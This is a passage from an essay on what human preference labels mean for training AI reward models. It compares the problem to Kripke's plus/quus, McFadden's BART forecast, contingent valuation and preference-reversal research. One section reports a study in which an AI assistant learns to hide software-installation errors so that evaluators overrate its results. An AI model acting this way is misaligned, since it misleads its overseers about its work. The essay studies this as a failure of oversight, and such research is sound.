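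Human mistakes break the tie in favor of the human simulator. If a person mislabels even one training case, the simulator reproduces the mistake, and the direct translator incurs a penalty for being right. Christiano and colleagues point this out but mostly set it aside, because their problem arises even with perfect labels. With real labels, the effect may be large. For the payroll program, for example, the reward model that copies the annotators' oversight gets a penalty of 0.50, while the other gets 1.86.

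This argument is about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a training method with no plausible way to fail, so they rule out a method if it might produce a human simulator. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and in practice that depends heavily on what the pretrained model already contains.

### Plus and quus

Philosophers have met a similar problem in arithmetic. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines "quus", an operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both operations. A sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant plus all along, so that 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

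The direct translator and the human simulator are related in much the same way, since they agree on every past case but differ on a new one. Kripke also considers the reply that people mean whatever operation they are disposed to carry out. But people are disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and on this view each mistake would correctly apply some strange operation. Similarly, if labels are purely records of choice, an annotator can never be wrong.

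But Kripke's sceptic goes further than the argument about labels. The sceptic lets us know everything about the person, including their private thoughts, and still concludes that there is no fact about which operation they meant. The argument about labels requires only that the data don't show the fact, even if there is one. The diamond is either in the vault or it isn't, and the annotators may, in the ordinary sense, want people to be paid correctly.

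Simplicity also helps somewhat with arithmetic, since plus is simpler than quus, though Kripke doesn't think this answers the sceptic. A teacher who suspects a pupil of using quus can ask for 68 + 57, and an answer of 125 rules out that version of quus, even if others remain. By contrast, asking people about the hard case in the vault makes the problem worse, because they confidently give the wrong answer, and the training data then counts against the right rule.

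### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Mindermann and Armstrong still think it's possible to infer what people want, because people do it all the time and often agree about what somebody else wanted and where that person went wrong. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these "normative assumptions" and suggest that developers find a minimal set to build in.

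For the payroll program, the developer can make the modest assumption that people want payroll figures to be right. Few would object to it, and it rules out the possibilities that the annotators secretly want wrong pay or want nothing. Favoring the simplest explanation of the labels would be too weak an assumption, while assuming that all errors are random is strong enough to produce confident mistakes. For the 300-year career, an assumption about which choices are errors would come close to answering the question that the annotators were supposed to answer.

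A developer could also avoid committing to one account of what people want. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) observes that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those consistent with the feedback, then treat it as the true one. It recommends choosing the option whose worst result across all those functions is least bad. This seems sensible when the functions are fairly similar. But if they include both a goal and its opposite, every substantial action is terrible under one of them, and the worst-case rule gives little guidance. The method therefore still needs an error model to rule out some of the functions first.

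### Better-informed labels

The most practical reply is to collect other kinds of data. The developer can tell annotators about the overtime fault, or give some of them a week with the program. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive judgements by people who see everything with many cheap ones by people who don't, and letting people question the system about what it did. The second option would require a reporter that answers like the direct translator.

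These methods assume that the better-informed choice is closer to what the annotator wants. That assumption is itself an error model, because it treats the change from +1.39 to −2.20 as the removal of a mistake. This is surely right for the payroll program, but it is less certain in general. Annotators who hear about one fault may give it too much weight, especially if nobody has looked as hard for faults in the other program. The methods also require someone to find the fault first.

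### Working backwards from what annotators believed

A developer who can't correct the annotators' beliefs may still be able to account for them. If an annotator approves a faulty program because it seems free of faults, that approval is good evidence about programs without faults. The developer was wrong to treat it as approval of the program as it really is.

Lang and colleagues write this idea into the standard formula. The annotator compares the values that the two outputs have on average, given what the annotator believes after seeing them:

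P(A preferred to B) = σ(expected value of A − expected value of B)

Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. People see only a log, and if they aren't suspicious enough of a log without errors, ordinary training teaches the assistant to hide failures. Lang and colleagues prove that when ordinary training misses the best policy in settings like this, the resulting policy leads people to overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifices real value so that people underestimate its results less, or both.

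Knowing what people believe helps, but it may not be enough. Let the clumsier payroll program have a value of 0. Let v be the value of the smoother program if it has no fault, and w its value with the fault. Suppose that annotators who look at the smoother program think there is a 10% chance of a fault. Their labels then give a single equation:

0.9v + 0.1w = 1.39

In one solution, v = 1.79 and w = −2.20, so people dislike the fault. In another, v = 1.00 and w = 4.90, so they love it. More labels from people in the same position cannot show which solution is correct. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of people's beliefs, the values could still be changed in any way that cancels out in every belief people hold. Labels from annotators who know about the fault would give w directly, and v could then be calculated.

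Lang and colleagues tested the method on four tiny software-installation problems, using a simulated annotator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while accounting for the annotator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the labels didn't determine the values well enough to identify the best policy. The labels didn't fully determine the values in one of the three successes either, so Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. They also proved that if the labels fully determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

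*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack, because real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer system. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, and the rating is the sum of the values of the features that seem to be present.

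Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points to a piece of code that seems valid and has no other notable features, but misses a security hole in it. If the evaluator noticed no holes in the other examples either, the developer can't tell from the ratings how much holes matter to the evaluator, or even whether the evaluator dislikes them. If the evaluator then rates another valid piece of code at −3 because it has an obvious hole, the hole must be worth −5. The developer can now correct the first rating from 2 to −3, although the evaluator never found that hole.

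To make the correction, the developer has to know which features matter, which ones are really present and which ones the evaluator thought were present. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model could supply the features. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, they would prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. The method also can't assign a value to a kind of fault unless people recognise it at least some of the time.

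Annotators also have beliefs about the system that will learn from their labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

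If the effect is real, a label favouring the fast drive is partly a bet that the car can repeat it safely. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs for an annotator as those whose labels lead to the best policy after training. This is close to a fifth answer, that a label stands for an instruction, whose quality depends on what the system learns from it. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that acted randomly half the time did best with labels based on that much randomness. But when it acted randomly a tenth of the time, it did better with labels based on no randomness than with accurate ones. Applying this idea requires knowing how capable the system will be after training, which is hard to know at the time of labelling.

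These belief models all treat a misleading label as a sound preference combined with a false or incomplete belief. That fits the payroll program well, but not the 300-year career, where there may be no settled preference to recover.

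## How economists predict preferences for goods nobody has chosen

Economists were predicting choices among things nobody had chosen long before AI developers needed to. A city planning a railway wants to know how many people will ride it, and a court may want to know what a clean coast is worth to people who will never visit it. In some of these cases, economists later compared the predictions with what people did. Those comparisons give some idea of when a score learned from one set of choices holds for another.

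Economists infer revealed preferences from choices that had consequences. A commuter who buys a season ticket presumably preferred it, at that price, to every other available option they knew of and could afford, unless the purchase was a mistake. But the purchase is not direct evidence about a railway that wasn't running. Stated preferences are what people report in surveys, which can include questions about a railway that hasn't been built. The answers support a forecast of what people will do only if such answers have matched behaviour elsewhere.

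A preference label falls between a revealed preference and a stated one. The annotator actually chooses an answer, but usually doesn't pay for it or have any use for it, so the label is closer to a stated preference.

### A new good made of familiar characteristics

The economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed a way to predict people's preferences for new goods from their preferences for existing ones. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976), a reprint of his 1966 paper, goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions, and people have preferences over the characteristics, not the goods themselves. For example, people buy orange juice for its vitamin C, potassium and taste, according to LibreTexts' *Lancasters (1966) Characteristics Model*. If a new good combines characteristics that people already trade off against one another, a forecaster can estimate its value before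 anyone has bought it.

Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, turned a similar idea into a forecasting method. McFadden first used it to study how California's highway department chose routes for freeways. Each option k has a value V_k, which is a weighted sum of its measured characteristics, plus a part that the economist can't see. If the unseen parts are independent of one another and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability that a person chooses option i is:

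P(i) = e^(V_i) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + … + e^(V_n))

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model has the same structure, except that a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

In an invented example, commuters' choices between cars and buses show that each minute of riding lowers a trip's utility by 0.04, each minute of walking or waiting by 0.10, and each dollar spent by 0.50.

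| | Riding | Walking and waiting | Cost | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 min | 0 min | $4 | −3.2 |
| Bus | 50 min | 10 min | $1 | −3.5 |
| Planned train | 25 min | 15 min | $2 | −3.5 |

The formula predicts that 57% of commuters will take the car and 43% the bus if there is no train. When the train is added, it predicts 40% for the car, 30% for the bus and 30% for the train, although nobody has ever taken the train.

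### The forecast for BART

McFadden tested the method on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway that was under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before the trains ran, estimated the weights from their existing journeys, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish version of the Nobel lecture, reports the results for the journeys to work of 631 people:

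| Way to work | Predicted share | Standard error | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 11.4 | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 | 6.2% |

The official forecast in 1973 had been that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work. McFadden (2002) writes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that this was loosely based on a model that treated travel between districts like gravitational attraction, "with a dollop of BART boosterism".

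McFadden admits that the near-perfect match was partly luck. With a standard error of 2.5 points, anything from about 1% to 11% would have been consistent with the model, though 15% would not. The team was also partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how far people would walk to a station. The predictions in the table combine weights from before the railway opened with the travel options each person had afterwards, so they are a good test of whether the weights carried over to a new kind of transport, but not of whether planners could foresee what the railway would be like.

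The model was much less accurate about individuals. For the 39 people who did take BART, the predicted probabilities of riding added up to only 11.2, an average of 29% each. For the other 592 people, the average was about 5%. The model could tell likely riders from unlikely ones, but its total was right because errors in both directions cancelled out. A city deciding how many trains to buy needs only the total, but a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of a thousand answers relies on the score of that one answer, so the errors don't cancel out.

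### The red bus and the blue bus

The formula has a well-known weakness when a new option closely resembles an old one. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the two options have equal values. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Nothing that commuters care about has changed, so half should still drive, with a quarter on each colour of bus. But the formula now has three options of equal value, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, raising the buses' combined share from 50% to 67%.

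The mistake comes from assuming that the unseen parts are independent. A commuter who likes the red bus for an unmeasured reason, such as being able to read on the way, will like the blue bus for the same reason. The formula treats the two as separate draws, which gives buses two chances to be chosen. It implies that the odds between any two options never depend on what else is available, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains. The Academy credits the economist Gérard Debreu with pointing out the problem in 1960.

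One remedy, the nested logit model, groups similar options together. In the simplest version, with two equally good buses that are each as attractive as driving, the buses' combined share is:

2^λ / (1 + 2^λ)

Here λ ranges from 0, when the buses are perfect copies, to 1, when they are as different from each other as each is from a car. The buses' combined share is 50% at λ = 0, about 59% at λ = 0.5 and 67% at λ = 1. The forecaster therefore needs to know which options people see as similar. In the BART test, the model predicted too many bus passengers and too few lone drivers, as one would expect if the new trains drew more people from buses than the formula allowed. Both errors were smaller than the standard errors, so this is only suggestive, but McFadden says the team handled substitution between modes far worse than later methods do.

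Reward models also have this problem when they fit one set of scores to labels from different pairs, even though each label compares only two answers. Suppose that 95% of annotators prefer a letter about a broken boiler to the same letter with a spelling mistake. The gap in score is then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Suppose also that annotators are evenly split between the letter with the mistake and a letter in a completely different style, so those two have equal scores. The formula then implies that 95% of annotators would prefer the corrected letter to the one in the other style. But correcting one spelling mistake would sway few annotators who like the other style, so the true figure might be 55%.

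No set of scores fits all three comparisons. Near-copies produce lopsided votes over tiny differences, and the formula converts a lopsided vote into a large difference in value. Such comparisons occur in practice. In *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two answers that ChatGPT offered a user side by side and describes them as very close.

### Asking what a bird is worth

Economists can study the choices commuters make, but they have no such record for a coast free of oil, because nobody can buy one. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Many Americans who would never see that coast still cared about the damage, and economists call the value they placed on the coast "passive use value". Economists measure this value with contingent valuation, a type of survey that describes a specific plan, such as escorts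 for tankers, and asks whether people would pay a given amount for it, or the most they would pay.

In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) reports that a survey for the state of Alaska estimated the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another spill like the Exxon Valdez. A separate estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation in the area at $4 million. Nearly all of the estimated damage therefore depended on whether the survey answers were valid. Both sides of the dispute had a stake in it, since Carson led the economic work for the government and Exxon paid for much of the research that criticised the method.

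Surveys may suffer from hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Carson cites a review of experiments in which the typical hypothetical figure was 1.35 times the real one. But when Carson and colleagues compared 616 survey estimates with estimates from behaviour, such as the cost of travelling to a fishing site, the survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones. Carson's explanation is that researchers in many experiments told people repeatedly that their answers would have no effect, whereas people answer more carefully if they believe that a government might act on the survey and make them pay. This is plausible, but the second comparison covered only goods whose value people also reveal through their behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about how people value a coast they will never visit.

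*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) contains the most famous evidence against the method. The researchers, working for Exxon, asked visitors to two shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl were dying. Different groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

| Birds saved | People in the analysis | Average payment | Median payment |
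|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The average payment was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds. Of six statistical comparisons between the groups' averages, four showed no significant difference and two were marginal. Desvousges and colleagues had excluded 29% of the 1,205 responses, mostly because people gave no number or wrote zero in protest, but other ways of cleaning the data gave similar results. They concluded that at least one assumption behind the method must be false. These assumptions include that people have well-defined preferences for the resource and that the survey doesn't shape those preferences.

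Carson replies that the groups also read what share of the bird population was at risk, given as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Someone who cares about whether the population survives, and not about how many birds die, could sensibly give similar answers to all three. When another economist, Hanemann, repeated the survey in a mall with shares of 1% and 10%, payments differed by a sizeable and significant amount. On this reading, the shoppers had a preference and the researchers varied the wrong characteristic. Carson also counts 30 tests in which separate groups valued a larger good more, including two large surveys in which the larger good was worth almost twice as much as the smaller.

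In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) criticizes contingent valuation surveys for hypothetical bias, large gaps between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up, and insensitivity to the size of the good. He thinks respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", and he would give such surveys "zero weight" in public decisions until their problems are solved. In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) reply that Hausman reviewed the evidence selectively and that the debate was still open.

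Carson's argument that people don't always ignore size is the stronger one, because 30 tests are enough to refute "always". But passing such a test shows only that answers move in the right direction. If a good is ten times larger and people offer twice as much, they may value each additional unit less, or they may be reacting to the word "larger". We can't tell which from the survey without an assumption about how people answer. Carson also grants that different ways of asking produce different values, as they do in market research. People can even choose one option but put a higher price on the other.

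### Moving a value to another place

A new survey is expensive, so governments often use benefit transfer, in which they take a value measured at one site and apply it to another. Suppose households near one lake would pay $40 a year for cleaner water. In a value transfer, an official uses the same $40 for a second lake. In a function transfer, the official takes the formula that relates payments at the first lake to factors such as income and distance, and enters the second lake's figures. A reward model does something like a function transfer when it scores an unseen output.

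Researchers can measure the error by also doing an original study at the second site and comparing the results. In *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013) collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39%. If the original study at the second lake found $40, a typical transfer would have given about $24 or $56. In slides with the same title, Kaul and colleagues give a mean error of 172% and a maximum of 7,496%. Without the most extreme 14% of cases, the mean falls to 42%. Some of the measured error comes from the original study at the second site, which isn't exact either.

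Transferring a function worked better than transferring a single value, and combining several studies tended to help. Transfers were less accurate for changes in quality than for changes in quantity. That is discouraging for reward models, which are now mainly used to judge qualities that no program can check.

More information about the new site doesn't always improve the prediction. *Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004) compared what people in different countries would pay to avoid episodes of ill health. Using one country's value to predict another's produced an average error of 38%, and adjusting for differences in income, health and other measured characteristics did not reduce it. The countries differed consistently in ways the researchers had not measured. *How Reliable are Meta-Analyses for International Benefit Transfers?* found that combining studies from several countries was, on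 average, no more accurate than taking a simple average of domestic studies. The errors could be large even when the statistical model explained the original studies well.

Transfer, which means reusing value estimates from earlier studies, is supposed to make valuation routine. Yet some experts think that doing it well takes as much skill as original research, according to the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. In medicine, *Do We Always Need a New Preference Study?* (Bui, Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed whether researchers could also reuse findings about patients' preferences between treatments in new contexts.

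### A reason to answer truthfully

Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if people do best for themselves by answering truthfully. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the best-known example in 1964. In its common form, a person states the most they would pay for a good, such as a mug. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated amount, the person buys the mug at the drawn price, and otherwise they don't buy it.

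The stated amount decides whether the person buys, but not what they pay. Suppose the mug is worth $6 to someone and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If the person states an amount b, the expected gain is:

(6b − b²/2) / 10

The expected gain is highest at b = 6, where it equals $1.80. Stating $8 adds only purchases at prices between $6 and $8, all of which lose money, and the expected gain falls to $1.60. Stating $4 misses worthwhile purchases at prices between $4 and $6, and the expected gain is again $1.60. Stating the true value is therefore best, but the incentive to be exact is weak, since an error of $1 lowers the expected gain by only 5 cents.

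The procedure works only if the experimenter can hand over the mug. For public goods, Carson relies on the result that a yes-or-no question gives people the same reason to be truthful as a binding vote if they believe their answer might affect the decision, if the government can make them pay, and if their answer won't change what the government offers them later. Researchers have proposed related incentives to get honest answers from AI systems.

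An annotator who is paid per label faces nothing like this, because the payment is the same for A as for B. The annotator has no financial reason to lie, but also none to read closely. At 50 cents a label, someone who spends four minutes on each comparison earns $7.50 an hour, and someone who spends one minute earns $30. It isn't surprising, then, that a worker admitted to Cox that they had chosen at random. Many annotators no doubt take care anyway, out of pride or interest.

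Developers can give annotators a stake in their labels by checking some of them against staff answers and dismissing annotators who disagree too often. This rewards effort, but it also changes what the labels measure, because annotators now do best by predicting what the staff would choose. That suits a developer that wants its own standard applied, but not one that wants to learn what annotators prefer. Users who choose between two answers to their own question have a more natural stake, because they need one of the answers.

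Having money at stake gives people a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't give them more information about what they are choosing. A firm that buys the payroll program with its own money may still miss the overtime fault until the clocks change. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure requires participants to state a price, so it produces a number even for someone who has no settled view.

### Applying the economists' conditions to reward models

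Economists' forecasts have done best when the new option combined known characteristics, the weight people gave each one stayed stable, and someone later compared the forecast with real choices.

McFadden could list the characteristics of a train before it ran, but a reward model has no such list and relies on whatever features its network has learned. If two features, such as accuracy and length, always occur together, the labels can't show how much each one matters. For a boiler letter, the important characteristics (firmness, accuracy and tone) probably appear in many combinations among the labelled answers. For the payroll program, if annotators overlook the overtime fault, the model can't learn from their labels how much that fault matters.

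The weights in the BART study had to hold for about three years, for the same people making the same kind of journey. Reward models need preferences to carry over much further. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the optimisation methods assume a stable reward, but human preferences keep drifting. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels people give at work carry over to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. The European health study suggests that differences between groups can persist after researchers adjust for everything they measured.

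The weight people give an attribute can also change as the attribute becomes more extreme. Carson mentions that people may welcome a modest increase in wolf numbers but dislike a large one. Similarly, more detail improves a short answer but can make a long one worse. This matters for a policy trained to maximise its score, because the training may push an attribute to an extreme.

McFadden's team used its model only to forecast ridership on a railway that others had already designed. Suppose BART's planners had instead generated thousands of designs and built the one with the highest predicted ridership. Since the model overestimated how far people would walk, the winning design might well have had fast trains, low fares and stations that hardly anyone could reach. A model that forecast an ordinary railway very well would then have been badly wrong about the design it was used to select.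 The BART result therefore supports using reward models to predict people's choices among ordinary answers much more than it supports training a policy to maximise the score.

Developers can easily compare predicted preferences with real choices for outputs that annotators haven't seen. They can show annotators new letters from the trained policy, or watch which ones users send, and correct the model where it was wrong. The payroll program needs a different check, because the same annotators would approve it again. Developers would have to follow the firms that used it and count the mistakes in their payslips, which would take months. Nobody has yet made a real choice about the 300-year career, so developers could only compare one set of stated answers with another.

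## Preferences formed by the question

People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they often work out a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists and political scientists have collected evidence of this for sixty years. The evidence contradicts the usual assumption of economists who predict choices from earlier choices, which is that people already have preferences and a good question will reveal them. If annotators also answer this way, some preference labels don't reflect any preference the annotator had before reading the question.

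### Noise, non-attitudes and constructed preferences

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can sharply change a survey's results.

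Someone with a constructed preference has relevant concerns but no settled view of how to weigh them, so their answer depends on which concern the question makes prominent. Noisy answers, by contrast, come from a person who has a settled preference but sometimes misreports it, for instance by clicking the wrong button.

A developer can tell these apart by asking again. Suppose annotators compare answers A and B, compare them again a month later, and then compare them under a new wording that means the same thing. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

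| | Chose A at first | Gave the same answer a month later | Chose A under the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference with noise | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Non-attitude | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Constructed preference | 70% | 90% | 30% |

In the first row, every annotator prefers A but picks B by mistake a fifth of the time, so two answers from the same person match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. More labels solve this problem because the errors average out and A gets the majority. Annotators with a constructed preference look more reliable than the noisy ones as long as the wording stays the same. If the developer uses each wording half the time, A gets 50% of the labels and the score gap is zero, as it is for the non-attitude.

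When people have no real preference (a "non-attitude"), their choices don't always split evenly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choice by differences that didn't exist, and none of them mentioned the pair's position.

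Repeating the question does not reveal whether annotators interpret it differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently and sincerely, but their labels will measure different things.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

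- A safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- A long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot and then putting a higher price on the safe bet was rare, and 83% of students never did it. Students reported preferences just as strong for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

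Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could. In their noise model, a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, whether choosing or pricing, and makes random errors at one rate in choices and another in prices. The answers fall into four groups:

- a: chose the safe bet and priced it higher (8.5% of answers in the first experiment)
- b: chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher (42.5%)
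- c: chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher (3.1%)
- d: chose the long shot and priced it higher (45.9%)

Whatever the two error rates are, the model implies:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no true preference combined with random errors fits the data. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

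Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas people who choose between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The relative size of the prizes influenced only the prices people set, and the relative size of the losses influenced only their choices.

In the third experiment, 14 people received long individual instructions, answered everything three times and played for real money. Six of them always reversed their preferences and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to persuade these eleven to change their inconsistent answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how the inconsistency could cost them money, and two refused.

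An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives an example of that last argument. A student had chosen the safe bet three times, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein pointed out that he would buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 401. He would then be 149 points poorer, and the same trades could be repeated. The student agreed that the pattern "ain't so good". But he felt that a price below 400 for the long shot wouldn't be right, and he was still sure he would be happier playing the safe bet.

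In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) say they designed their experiments to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals as applied to economics. Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals persisted through all of Grether and Plott's changes to the method. Grether and Plott also reported that real payments made the reversals stronger, though later researchers have questioned the measure behind that comparison.

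AI developers also use both formats. Some ask annotators to rate each answer separately, while others ask which of two answers is better. If the two formats draw attention to different qualities, as they did with the bets, two companies could hire the same annotators and end up with reward models that disagree about whether answer A or answer B should score higher.

### An arbitrary price and a sensible order

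Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that the price people will pay for a product can depend on an unrelated number. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which rewards truthful answers. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

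Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. Because $25 is within the range for the ordinary wine, a person asked whether they would pay that much has to decide on an answer. If they say yes, they then have to value the better wine at more than $25. Their later answers are consistent with each other, and an observer who saw only those answers could easily mistake them for signs of a preference that existed before the question.

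Another of their experiments shows that the first price people name affects later ones. Ninety students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise for 300 seconds. Those who had just priced a shorter noise asked for $5.56, while those who had just priced a longer one asked for $3.65. The students also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their social security numbers had influenced the prices but had no detectable influence on this ranking.

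The effect of irrelevant numbers on valuations varies a great deal between studies. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people roll a die to generate a price, asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then asked for their lowest selling price. People with high and low rolls asked for almost the same amount, €6.07 and €5.79. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis also found very weak effects for common goods, according to the abstract quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*. But the research blog Data Colada reports that the original anchoring result replicates every year in a university class, and that another team reproduced it with real purchases. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that they may have found no effect because wine is familiar, or because people who roll a die themselves can see that the number means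 nothing.

The stable rankings are encouraging for preference labels, since a label records a comparison and not a price. But comparisons also depend on how the options are presented. Ariely and colleagues describe a study by Hsee and others (1999) about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the first, while people who saw them side by side preferred the second. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for a district, but a drunk driving conviction is easy to judge.

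Annotators usually see two answers side by side, whereas users usually see one. Suppose one answer to a question about tenancy law cites nine cases but is condescending, and another cites three and is polite. An annotator who sees both may choose the first because it cites more cases. A user who sees only that answer has no reason to be impressed by nine citations, but will notice the tone.

### Whether practice reveals a preference

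Plott later accepted the reversals but denied that preferences are arbitrary. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and they discover their existing preferences through practice, feedback and real stakes. Ioannidis and colleagues note that economists often give less weight to anomalies in one-off decisions, because experience in markets might remove them.

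If Plott is right, people's answers should settle with practice, and on the same values wherever people started. Some evidence is consistent with this. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) made reversals less common in their experiments on markets and incentives. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals have gone equally often in both directions, as we would expect if they were random errors.

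However, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found preference reversals among experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people a sample of an unpleasant noise, then asked them nine times to name the payment they would need to hear it again, with real money at stake. People first asked about 50 cents demanded 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents. The gap didn't close over the nine rounds.

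They then ran the task as auctions among groups of six to eight people. Bids converged within each group, but on different values depending on the group's starting number. Winners earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the groups with the high starting number and 8 cents in the groups with the low one. Ioannidis and colleagues likewise found that people's valuations of wine became more alike within each trading group. Agreement after trading therefore doesn't show that people have discovered what they wanted, because they may just have adjusted to the others in their group.

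The hypothesis is plausible for things people buy and use often, because they find out whether they like them. Most people also have long practice at judging the qualities of a letter about a broken boiler. But annotation provides little of the feedback that Plott's account requires, because annotators don't send the letter or run the payroll program and so never learn whether they chose well. Checks against staff answers do give annotators feedback, but they could make the labels converge on a value that none of the annotators held beforehand, as happened with the auction bids. Some questions also concern things that nobody can gain experience of, such as living for 300 years.

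### Annotators who contradict themselves

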